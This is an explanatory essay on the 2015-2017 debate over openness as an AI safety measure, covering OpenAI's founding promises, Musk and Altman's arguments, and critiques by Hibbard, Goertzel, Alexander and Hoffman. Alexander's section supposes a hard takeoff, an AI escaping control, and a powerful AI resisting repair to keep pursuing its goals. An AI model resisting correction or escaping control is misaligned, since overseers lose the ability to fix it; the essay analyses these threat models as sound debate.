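# Openness as an AI Safety Measure: The Arguments of 2015 to 2017 and Their Revision

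## What openness means in AI and what it meant in 2015

Openness in artificial intelligence means making research papers, code, the data a system learned from or the finished system public. Developers have long published some of these and held back others, mostly for scientific and commercial reasons. Around 2015, another reason for openness became prominent, as several researchers and laboratories argued that it would make advanced AI safer. The best known was OpenAI, a laboratory that started as a non-profit in December 2015 and was named after the idea.

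Most of the arguments are older than OpenAI, and some of the reasoning came from software engineering and cryptography. People still use these arguments in 2026, but "open" now mostly refers to the trained model, whereas in 2015 it mostly referred to papers and code.

### The parts of AI work that can be open

Building a modern AI system produces several separate things that a developer can publish. Researchers devise a method and describe it in a paper, and programmers turn the method into code. The code runs over a large body of data, on many specialised chips, and gradually adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer can also publish information about its project, such as how it keeps the system safe, what the system can do, or its plans for what to build next and who will control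 it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017): source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He treated each as a matter of degree. He noted that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, for instance by putting live webcams and microphones in its offices. His list has no separate entry for weights, which a list written today would almost certainly include.

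Suppose a company trains a large language model and publishes only a paper explaining how. A rival who reads the paper still has to write the code, gather the data and pay for the training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the company also publishes its training code, the rival has less code to write but still has to pay for the computing. If the company posts the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model the same day, because the company has already paid for the training. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behavior). Some will adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and others will remove the refusals its makers built in.

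The company cannot take the weights back, either. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers host code and models, can delete their copies, and that stops many casual users. Copies on private machines survive. When a model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can repair a fault for every user at once, whereas the maker of a downloadable model can only publish the repair and hope that people install it. (Nobody can unpublish a paper, of course. But a great deal of work and money stands between reading a paper and having a working system.)

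*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the component that splits text into units the model can process, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run it. With a closed model, users send text in and get text back, but cannot see what happens in between. "Open source" is often confused with "open-weight", but it is a stricter label. It normally implies that the training code and data are public too, under a licence with few restrictions. Meta's Llama models do not meet that standard because Meta released the weights and the code for running them, but not the training code, and its licence restricts what users may do. Some arrangements fall between open and closed. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its servers without giving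 them the weights.

### Practice in 2015

The largest companies in the field already published a great deal. Bostrom recorded that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. Many other companies were more secretive, especially those working on particular applications.

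The big companies also gave away software tools. On 16 January 2015, Facebook released modules for Torch, a shared toolkit for building neural networks, the type of system behind most modern AI (The Next Web, *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools*, 2015). On some network designs, the modules ran up to 23.5 times faster than the fastest public code. Microsoft (2015) introduced its own toolkit, CNTK, in April 2015, at first for academic researchers, and moved it to GitHub under a looser licence the following January. Google released TensorFlow to anyone under a permissive licence on 9 November 2015. Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, explained that Google's previous system was tied so closely to its internal infrastructure that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. Baidu followed in January 2016 with Warp-CTC, a library useful in speech recognition.

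Facebook and Google did not list safety among their reasons. Facebook's *FAIR open sources deep learning modules for Torch* gave a scientific reason, that progress speeds up when researchers share their tools as well as their results. The press saw commercial reasons too. The Register's *China's Google clone Baidu also open-sources its AI blueprints* (2016) described Baidu's release as a bid to become a standard in a growing market. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Open Sources Deep Learning, AI Toolkit On GitHub* (2016) said that companies that released their internal tools got free improvements to their code and potential recruits who already knew how to use it. The Conversation's *Why big tech companies are open-sourcing their AI systems* added that a company whose software becomes the foundation for other people's products can later buy the successful ones. Bostrom pointed out that talented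 young researchers want to publish to build a reputation, so a laboratory that forbids publication will struggle to hire them, which gives even a company with no interest in the general welfare a reason to be open.

InformationWeek observed that none of the firms offering tools gave outsiders access to the huge datasets on which they trained their own models. Rivals could use the tools, but they still lacked the data, which was the hardest part to obtain.

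Weights hardly came up, although Dean and Monga did promise to release a complete image-recognition model, which they presented as a convenience for users. Few models in 2015 were worth stealing, and there was little reason to see this release differently. A model of that kind can name the objects in a photograph but cannot write a program or advise anyone on chemistry, so it mattered very little that Google could never recall it.

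That changed as models became more general and more expensive. By August 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared, the concern was that once a developer releases a model's weights, risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year, and it treats the theft of closed weights as a serious danger.

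Old and new arguments about "openness" are often about different things. People who defended it in 2015 mostly defended the right of rivals to learn a method, and the cost of training still limited who could use it. Their successors usually defend the release of a finished product. An argument that is sound in one case can be weak in the other. Releasing weights gives working AI to far more people than publishing a paper does. Weights are also harder to inspect than source code, because an outsider can read code line by line, whereas weights are billions of unlabelled numbers that people can test but not simply read.

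### Where the safety reasoning came from

The idea that public inspection makes a system safer has a well-known origin in software. On 21 May 1997 the programmer Eric Raymond presented an essay, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, at a Linux conference. Volunteers wrote the Linux operating system together over the internet, under the direction of Linus Torvalds, and Raymond wanted to explain why it worked so well. Torvalds released new versions constantly, sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as co-developers. Most developers, including Raymond, had believed that large programs needed long intervals between releases, so that users would encounter as few bugs as possible.

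Raymond's explanation, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law. He also put it more formally and carefully, writing that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording because the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and he thought finding it was harder.

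The law depends on variety among users, because each one strains the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools to the search for bugs. Volunteers are also not a random sample, since only people who care about the program and have some skill will send in a working repair. Raymond was writing about code that people could read and change, in a project where each new release included the repairs for everyone who installed it. It takes evidence to establish whether the same thing happens with AI models, and some of that evidence came later, from outside researchers who worked on released models.

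An older rule in cryptography supports a similar conclusion. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system". Hiding how a system works and trusting that nobody will find out is called security through obscurity, a term security engineers generally use as a criticism. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, designers should not rely on keeping a design secret, but they need not publish it, and security still depends on one small secret, the key. Applied to AI, the rule suggests that a system's safety should not depend on hiding its design.

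### The debate before OpenAI

The early debate relied on three concepts. The control problem is how to build advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that those who control advanced AI use it for the common good. Bostrom called these the two paramount problems that extremely advanced AI would bring. Solving one does not solve the other, because an AI that perfectly obeys a dictator is under control but still dangerous to everyone else. The third concept, a hard takeoff, is a very fast jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. If one happens, the first project to get there may face no serious rival, and nobody else will have time to respond. If progress is gradual, competitors can catch up and governments can act.

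Bill Hibbard made the case for openness in *Open Source AI* (2008), years before OpenAI existed. Hibbard, who had written open-source visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin, worried that AI would let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else. He argued that the designers of superhuman AI would in effect be acting on behalf of all humanity, and that with so much at stake they would be intensely tempted to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual remedy for corruption, and he argued that for AI it had to include an open design. He also doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it developed. Without a proof, he thought it best to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws, and even a proof would need public checking.

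Hibbard accepted that an open design might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI, but he expected competent and benign developers to stay ahead and their "good guy" AIs to hold back the "bad guy" ones. This depended on having enough time, and he expected perhaps years or even decades between human-level AI and any explosive growth. Eight years later Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, still thought a fast takeoff unlikely. He expected a few large AIs to dominate, since few institutions could afford the computing power. He looked to governments, pushed by public opinion, to detect and stop secret projects, and thought AI would be good at detecting them.

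The case for secrecy came from some of the first people to work on AI safety. Hibbard's 2008 paper criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leading researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. A participant in a 2011 online discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, described Yudkowsky as reluctant to release work that he thought relevant to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. The reasoning was that insights into general intelligence help careless builders as well as careful ones, so a careful project that publishes everything can never build a lead. This argument did not require any existing result to be dangerous by itself.

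The institute was not uniformly secretive, though. In 2008 it helped to fund the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled in 2010 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In early 2013 it was deciding case by case what to publish, and it discussed low-risk questions in public. It did not make non-disclosure its default until November 2018, a step that Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called a break with the field's traditional openness.

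OpenCog's developers made fairly cautious claims. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought open development was probably safer but called this an intuition. They cited Linus's Law and distrusted self-appointed elites. They pointed out that a closed group can lose control of its work through a defector, an internal takeover or an outside attack. They also conceded that terrorists might copy an open project and use it destructively. Terrorist groups had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already public, but Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could say how far that would hold.

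These discussions and those around OpenAI's launch produced four arguments for openness as a safety measure. The power-distribution argument is that openness makes AI safer because no single company, person or state then controls it. The counterbalance argument is that if many people have AIs, those AIs will restrain a dangerous AI or a malicious user. The many-eyes argument extends Raymond's reasoning from bugs to dangers, so that outsiders who can inspect a system will find and fix what its makers miss. The commitment argument is that developers racing one another will feel less pressure to hurry if they can credibly promise one another a share of AI's benefits.

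## OpenAI's launch in December 2015 and its reasons for openness

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015 in a short post on its website. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, signed it with their team. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. They and the other donors had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The post contains little argument. Musk and Altman gave most of the reasoning in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published at the same time.

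### What OpenAI promised

In the post, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would advance AI in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. It said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It also said it believed AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

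These promises are weaker than the laboratory's name suggests. OpenAI said it would encourage staff to publish, which left it free to withhold work. It did not promise to publish everything, or to publish anything by a particular date, and it did not mention training data or finished models. The line about distribution describes how AI should be distributed but does not commit OpenAI to any particular release.

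Two copies made on launch day have a slightly different version of that line. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied it from the web page shortly before midnight. Both have "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's page today lacks "safely", so the sentence no longer makes distribution conditional on safety. The shorter wording was probably in circulation almost from the start, so it probably doesn't reflect a later retreat from caution. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) quoted it in a news item dated 11 December, and the blogger Scott Alexander quoted it six days later in *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex essay critical of the project.

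Many people understood OpenAI to have promised more. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune on launch day that the laboratory would make any advances public. Altman encouraged that impression when he told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". In a February 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk likewise recalled OpenAI as an "open source" non-profit meant as a counterweight to Google.

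The founders were more guarded in their legal papers. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated three days before the launch and later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California, commits the company to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" leave nearly everything to the company's judgement. In 2016 OpenAI went somewhat further with the US tax authorities. It told them it would regularly release research results and share its software under open-source licences, while keeping ownership of its intellectual property, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also wrote that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, The Himalayan Times reported.

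The programmer Simon Willison has traced the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, and the one for 2016 includes a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". This differs from publishing code, because a laboratory can tell outsiders what it is building and how powerful it has become without giving them the means to build it.

OpenAI's staff soon said publicly that they might not always publish. In January 2016 they answered questions on Reddit, and Futurism reprinted a selection. When a participant asked what they would do if openness and safety conflicted, Brockman replied that only the mission was fixed and that everything else, including openness, was "a tactic". He said they would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled. He also allowed for rare commercial exceptions, such as an important collaboration that required OpenAI to write proprietary code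 for a company. Sutskever added that if OpenAI discovered something that made malicious systems easy to build, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI. On a later version of its About page, written when it had 60 research and engineering staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit" but expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies on safety grounds.

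### The case Musk and Altman made to Levy

Musk told Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He reasoned that if everyone had AI powers, no single person or small set of people could have an AI superpower. In the longer extracts in Slate Star Codex, he presented this as a choice between many AIs and a small number, and concluded that many was "probably" good. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that everyone would be able to use it, rather than "say, just Google".

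Musk and Altman were talking to a journalist and did not set out their premises. Written out in full, the power-distribution argument goes roughly like this:

1. Very capable AI will give whoever controls it great power over other people.
2. If development continues as it is, one company or a small group may end up as the only one with such AI.
3. Nobody could stop that group if it misused its power.
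4. Publishing AI research and code puts comparable AI into many hands.
5. So publishing makes AI safer.

Levy then asked about the obvious difficulty. If he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's work, wouldn't OpenAI be empowering him? Musk called this an excellent question and said that they had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered with an analogy. Most humans are good, and together they contain the bad ones. In the same way, he expected a large number of AIs to hold back "the occasional bad actors". What worried him was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that one AI went off the rails, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, there would be nothing to counteract it. This is the counterbalance argument:

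1. Some people who have AI will try to do harm with it, and some AIs may go wrong by themselves.
2. Most people mean well, and they will use their AIs to resist the harm.
3. If many people have AIs of similar strength, those who mean well will together be stronger than any one attacker or faulty AI.
4. If only one very powerful AI exists, nothing can resist it.
5. So a world with many AIs is safer than a world with one.

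The two arguments are easy to conflate, and Musk and Altman mostly did so. The power-distribution argument is about preventing anyone from getting too far ahead, whereas the counterbalance argument is that dangerous people will have AI but everyone else will contain them. Either could be right without the other. For example, there could be a world in which nobody can seize control but many people can cause disasters.

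Brockman gave a more careful version of the argument in March 2016, in a draft reply to a fact checker from Wired. The draft is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence. He thought that a large number of agents could restrain a single bad actor, provided that they all had "about the same capabilities". He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

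### What both arguments take for granted

Musk and Altman talked throughout about who would use AI, and so assumed that people would be able to control it. Altman allowed for an AI that goes wrong, but his remedy was other AIs that still do what their owners want. If everyone has built their AI from the same published code, a flaw in that code will be in all of them, and there may be no sound AIs to contain the faulty ones. This problem may have looked smaller than it was because Musk described AI as an extension of human will. He meant the phrase quite literally. Inverse reported in 2016 that he hoped to connect benevolent AI directly to the human brain, and that he already regarded people's phones and computers as a "digital tertiary self". An AI that is part of a person raises fewer questions about control than one that acts by itself, which is the kind OpenAI was working on.

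Altman's analogy with human society also assumes that defence can keep up with attack. Societies contain violent people fairly well because one person can usually do only limited damage before others step in. A powerful tool may remove that limit, and it may help attackers more than defenders. The number of good people also matters less if an attacker needs to succeed only once. In some areas, AI could well help defenders more. A bank, for example, can use it to find the holes in its software before a thief does. It is much less clear what a million well-meaning people with AIs could do in the first week after somebody released an engineered virus.

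The counterbalance argument also depends on timing. Brockman's condition, that the agents have about the same capabilities, would fail in a hard takeoff, and even gradual progress may not produce a balance. Hibbard supported openness but rejected the idea that slow progress would lead to many AIs of roughly equal power. He expected early leaders to use their intelligence to make money and spend it on more intelligence, so latecomers would fall further behind.

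The last assumption is that having the methods gives people real power. In the Reddit session, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, said that roughly three things limited progress in AI: computing power, data and algorithms. Publishing papers and code gives other people only the algorithms. Another founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, was asked about data that companies might lend to OpenAI but not to the public. He said that OpenAI would mostly use public datasets, and would otherwise either ask the company to release an anonymised version or use the private data as little as possible. Nobody in the session offered a comparable plan for computing power.

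In private, though, Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016 that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He thought massive computer clusters were well worth having but less important. If ideas are the scarce resource, publishing them does spread power. This view was defensible when a small team could train a leading system, but it became much harder to defend once training became very expensive.

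This assumption is also in tension with a common answer to the Dr. Evil question. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, a response to guidelines from a 2017 conference, Hibbard argued that giving algorithms to "bad guys" does not give them much of an advantage, because what their systems really need is data about the world. But ordinary people need data too, so if published methods are of little use to Dr. Evil, they are also of little use to the people who are supposed to balance him. To argue that openness spreads power without spreading much danger, one would have to show that methods help many well-meaning users considerably more than they help a few malicious ones.

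Publication also helps those who are ahead. Google could read OpenAI's papers as easily as a student could, and it had far more computers for testing the ideas. Altman told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Some open-source licences do require sharing, to stop companies from keeping their improvements to public work to themselves. Without such a rule, a leading company could add OpenAI's discoveries to its own secret ones and keep its lead.

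### Who argued that outsiders would find the dangers

OpenAI did not use the many-eyes argument at its launch. Neither Brockman and Sutskever in their post nor Musk and Altman in their exchanges with Levy about Dr. Evil and Google claimed that outsiders would find dangers the laboratory had missed. The closest anyone came was in the Reddit session, where Sutskever called AI research a community effort and hoped that the wider field would discuss the future problems its work might cause. He did not connect this discussion with inspecting OpenAI's code. It is therefore wrong to credit OpenAI with having promised safety through public inspection in 2015, since other people made that argument.

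Those people came mainly from the older open-source AGI movement. Goertzel and Pitt had argued in 2012 that a closed project struggles to attract as much criticism as a public codebase, and that outside theorists cannot find flaws in a design they cannot see. In March 2016 Goertzel, Hibbard, the roboticist David Hanson and two others pointed out in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that experimental AI systems had already reached their goals in ways that violated their designers' unstated assumptions. If the workings of AI were public, they argued, the world's computer scientists could search for such weaknesses and propose repairs, as the Linux community does with its operating system.

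The article accompanied a petition, *Transparent AI*, which Hibbard and Goertzel conceived with Nick Baladis, a student at MIT, and which iCog Labs, an Ethiopian AI company, put online. The petitioners welcomed OpenAI as a step in the right direction, but besides open code, they wanted the public to know what AI was being used for. Hibbard's example was the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which trade secrecy had let the company misrepresent what its software did. He was most afraid of AI that would subtly persuade its users in conversation on behalf of paying clients, and he thought people could resist this if they could see it.

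Some people who worried about AI risk agreed with only half of this. In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a thread in the campaign's discussion group, Victoria Krakovna thanked Hibbard for the petition but thought it was a mistake to combine the two demands. She considered transparency about what AI is used for and how it works very important, but thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if buggy code reached laypeople who could do harm with it. Her objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with Linux. People who aren't looking for faults also download public programs, and if a system is dangerous, they may run it before anyone has found the fault.

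Goertzel answered other critics a few days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. Many had told him that AGI would be so profitable that big companies would buy up any small group with an important idea. He replied that not everyone was for sale, and that some people, such as OpenAI's backers, were already rich. He was thus relying on the independence of a few wealthy donors, even though the movement opposed concentrated power.

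### What the founders wrote in private

The founders' emails from 2015 became public years later through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. The emails show that the founders believed some of what they said at the launch, but also that they had other motives and that their plans for openness had limits from the beginning.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he would rather see "someone other than Google" build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, structured so that the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. This was an argument about who should build AI first. It required OpenAI to move faster than Google, and publishing its methods would not obviously help with that.

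A month later, on 24 June, Altman described the mission in an email to Musk as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". He was therefore making the power-distribution argument privately almost six months before OpenAI was announced, so it was not invented for the press. But the structure he proposed in the same email was quite centralised. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also wanted an "ongoing conversation" about which work they should open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

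On 20 November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected to the corporate structure but not to this rule. The announcement three weeks later did not mention it, and the bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 contain no such clause. The directors could still have blocked a dangerous release, because the bylaws give the board general authority over the corporation, and the rule may have survived in the contracts. But the public never heard of this rule, which was the most concrete limit on openness the founders had discussed and would have been a good answer to Levy's question.

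The drafts of the announcement changed in the same cautious direction. In Musk's version of 8 December, the company's underlying philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", so that the power of digital intelligence would not become too concentrated. In his revision an hour later, Altman kept this promise and wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". OpenAI dropped both phrases from the published text, where it said that AI should be widely spread but no longer that it would spread the technology as widely as it could.

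The main practical purpose of the announcement was recruitment. When Musk sent Altman his draft, he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In November, Brockman had told Musk that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those they wanted to hire. Brockman hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, which he thought was also the best way to become a leading institution. Musk also wanted public support, and he insisted on announcing $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

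OpenAI could not match those companies' pay. It first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 each, while Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. On the morning of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was preparing large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and the next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. OpenAI therefore needed something to offer besides money, and researchers highly value the freedom to publish, as Bostrom observed. In January 2016 Sutskever told his colleagues that sharing was useful for recruitment.

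Musk seems to have sincerely feared concentrated power, so the safety argument was probably more than a recruiting pitch. In February 2016, he told Brockman privately that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. But a founder with that fear could have built a strong rival to DeepMind and kept its methods secret. The need to hire helps explain why OpenAI published instead.

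## Early objections and OpenAI's private reply, December 2015 to January 2016

Six days after the launch, on 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed with the founders that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, and he thought that power made their plan reckless. Musk and Altman had talked to Levy about who would use such an AI, but Alexander doubted that anyone would be able to use it.

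### Alexander's case against publishing

He opened with a parable in which a group of rich and powerful people in 1920 feared that the first country to build an atomic bomb would rule the world. Uranium was scarce, so one country might corner the supply. The group's physicists therefore invented a bomb that needed no uranium and that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but assembling it slightly wrong would blow up half the planet. The group sent instructions to every household in the world. Within a week both hemispheres had been destroyed, so no country ever monopolised atomic weapons.

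Alexander thought Levy's Dr. Evil was the wrong character to worry about, because the danger could come from people who meant no harm. He wrote that if Dr. Evil could use a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since somebody would have solved the control problem. He proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he will test his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first.

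Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". He argued that Dr. Amoral would win any fair race against Dr. Good, because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving his team a large enough lead to use part of it for safety work. Publishing removes that lead. If Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles of AI and holds off on building anything powerful, but posts its findings online, Dr. Amoral can download the plans, run them on his supercomputer and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

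Altman had argued that most people are good and can together contain the rest. Alexander reasoned from the worst case, a single careless developer. Which of them is right depends on whether people can stop a dangerous AI after somebody has switched it on. If they can, it helps to have many careful people with AIs of their own, but otherwise those people offer no protection, however many there are.

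Alexander gave two reasons to fear that they couldn't. The first was a hard takeoff. He imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has begun to build a ring around the sun by 1 February. He pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suggested that the difficult engineering might all lie below the level of a cow, and that developers would then only have to add more simulated neurons. In that case, there would be little point in making sure that everyone has an AI, because soon after the first useful one appeared, nobody would "have" the AIs in any meaningful sense. These analogies make a hard takeoff conceivable but are weak evidence that one will happen, since the pace of evolution is a poor guide to the pace of engineering. Alexander admitted that he didn't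 have the space to present the arguments properly.

The second reason was the control problem. Google Maps has a fairly simple task, excellent engineers and tens of millions of users, yet it still occasionally directs someone over a cliff. Google can quietly fix such faults, but a more powerful AI might resist repair, because a repair would stop it from pursuing whatever goals it had ended up with. Developers would therefore have to find the faults while the AI was still weak. Even then, they could not be sure that a system that behaved well with the intelligence of a cow would still do so when it had many more ways to cause trouble. If Dr. Amoral has the same program, Dr. Good loses the weeks or years of testing at that early stage.

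Alexander conceded that OpenAI might be right if AI "saunters lazily" from below human ability to above it. In that case, he thought, there would probably be many AIs of roughly equal strength, and people would be able to adjust them until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controls the AIs, and he thought OpenAI's model made the most sense under those conditions.

He mostly compared that world, where progress is slow and control is easy, with one where progress is sudden and control is difficult. If progress were sudden but AIs stayed obedient, he agreed that Dr. Evil would be a real threat and said that nobody should be giving him research. He said much less about slow progress with poor control, although this looks most like the decade that followed, when AI improved over years rather than in a month and developers still struggled to control it reliably. The essay's argument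 about a race applies only partly to this case. People have time to watch systems fail, and outsiders may help to repair them, but a careless developer can still do damage with what others publish.

### Whether governments would restrain a dominant company

Alexander also argued that the benefits of openness were small, and he considered three fears the founders might have. The first was that one company would dominate AI, but Microsoft had dominated personal computing, and Apple and Google had then outcompeted it. The second was that the rich would get better AI than the poor, but software costs almost nothing to copy. The third was that somebody would use AI to seize real power. If progress is slow, he argued, the government will notice and act when a company becomes, say, a quarter as powerful as itself, so openness isn't needed to prevent the takeover. If progress is too fast for the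 government to respond, the result is a hard takeoff, which openness wouldn't prevent either.

The dilemma is clever, but its first half relies on a good deal of trust in governments. Alexander expected the United States to break up a company that monopolised AI, "the same way they kept threatening to break up Microsoft". But a government may not carry out such a threat, and in his own account competitors humbled Microsoft. It would also be hard to tell when a company had become a quarter as powerful as the state. A company that supplies the army, the tax office and most of the country's employers with AI could gain a great deal of influence without challenging anyone.

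In his March 2016 reply, Hibbard raised the related problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. He thought AI was an ideal candidate because it is so complex that regulators would depend on the companies to explain it. His remedy was a public that knew what AI was being used for. This is a good answer to Alexander, although it supports openness about plans and uses more directly than it supports publishing code.

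Alexander had even less to say about a government that was itself the danger. His example was the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He observed that, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it mostly failed to press its advantage. But one country's restraint over a few years is weak evidence. The monopoly also ended because Soviet spies stole the plans, and the world Alexander went on to describe as "pretty okay" is one in which several countries have the bomb. That gives some support to Musk's preference for many holders over one, but not to sending the plans to every household. Few countries have nuclear weapons largely because the materials are so hard to get.

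Alexander's argument did not ultimately depend on governments succeeding. He wrote that even Google taking over the world would be far less bad than the likely destruction of the human race. Most people would agree with this ranking, but a decision also depends on how likely each outcome is and how much publishing changes the odds, and Alexander gave no estimates. A reader who thinks a hard takeoff is very unlikely and a permanent dictatorship is fairly likely could accept everything he said about the stakes and still side with OpenAI. Bostrom later examined this trade-off in much more detail.

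### Hibbard on hardware and Hoffman on rivals

Hibbard replied that Dr. Amoral owns a supercomputer, whereas anyone can build the bomb in the parable from a car. He argued that only a few institutions could afford the computing for the first human-level AI, so publishing the code would not let everyone build one. He expected governments to find and stop secret projects, because these would use so many resources and would have to interact with the world to learn. Hibbard thus relied on governments as heavily as Alexander did, but for a different purpose.

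He then argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely. He reasoned that whoever won the race to human-level AI would already be using a huge amount of hardware fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. Gathering knowledge would also take time. And he doubted that a developer could simply add neurons. Across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand, any neuron can reach any other in about 2.6 steps. To keep that number so low, larger brains need more connections per neuron. If AI is similar, each increase in size would take more resources than the last.

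Hibbard's premise about computing has held up well. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. His conclusion about takeoff is less secure, because a laboratory that uses its hardware efficiently by the standards of its day could still discover a much better method, and artificial networks need not share the wiring of mammal brains. Hibbard wrote only that explosive growth "may be difficult" if brains are a good model.

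His argument works for published methods but much less well for published weights, which spare Dr. Amoral the cost of training. It also gives little support to OpenAI's original case. If only a few institutions can use the published code, publishing it doesn't give everyone an AI, and there would be only a handful of AIs instead of the many Musk wanted. Hibbard could accept this because he wanted openness so that the public could watch those few institutions. He asked how anyone was supposed to know that Dr. Good really was good, and he did not think humanity should trust its fate to any organisation that built AI in secret.

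A year later, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had made the race worse. He wrote that DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead and could have slowed down to check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but that it could no longer do so with a credible rival close behind. Two such teams can also rush each other without either being reckless. Each trusts itself more than the other, so if one starts to cut corners out of fear, the other sees this and decides it had better finish first.

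OpenAI would have this effect even if it published nothing. Hoffman also objects to its openness, because shared results make it easier to create still more close competitors to DeepMind, some of which may care less about safety. DeepMind and OpenAI had at least put some resources into safety research, but nobody could know who else was reading the papers.

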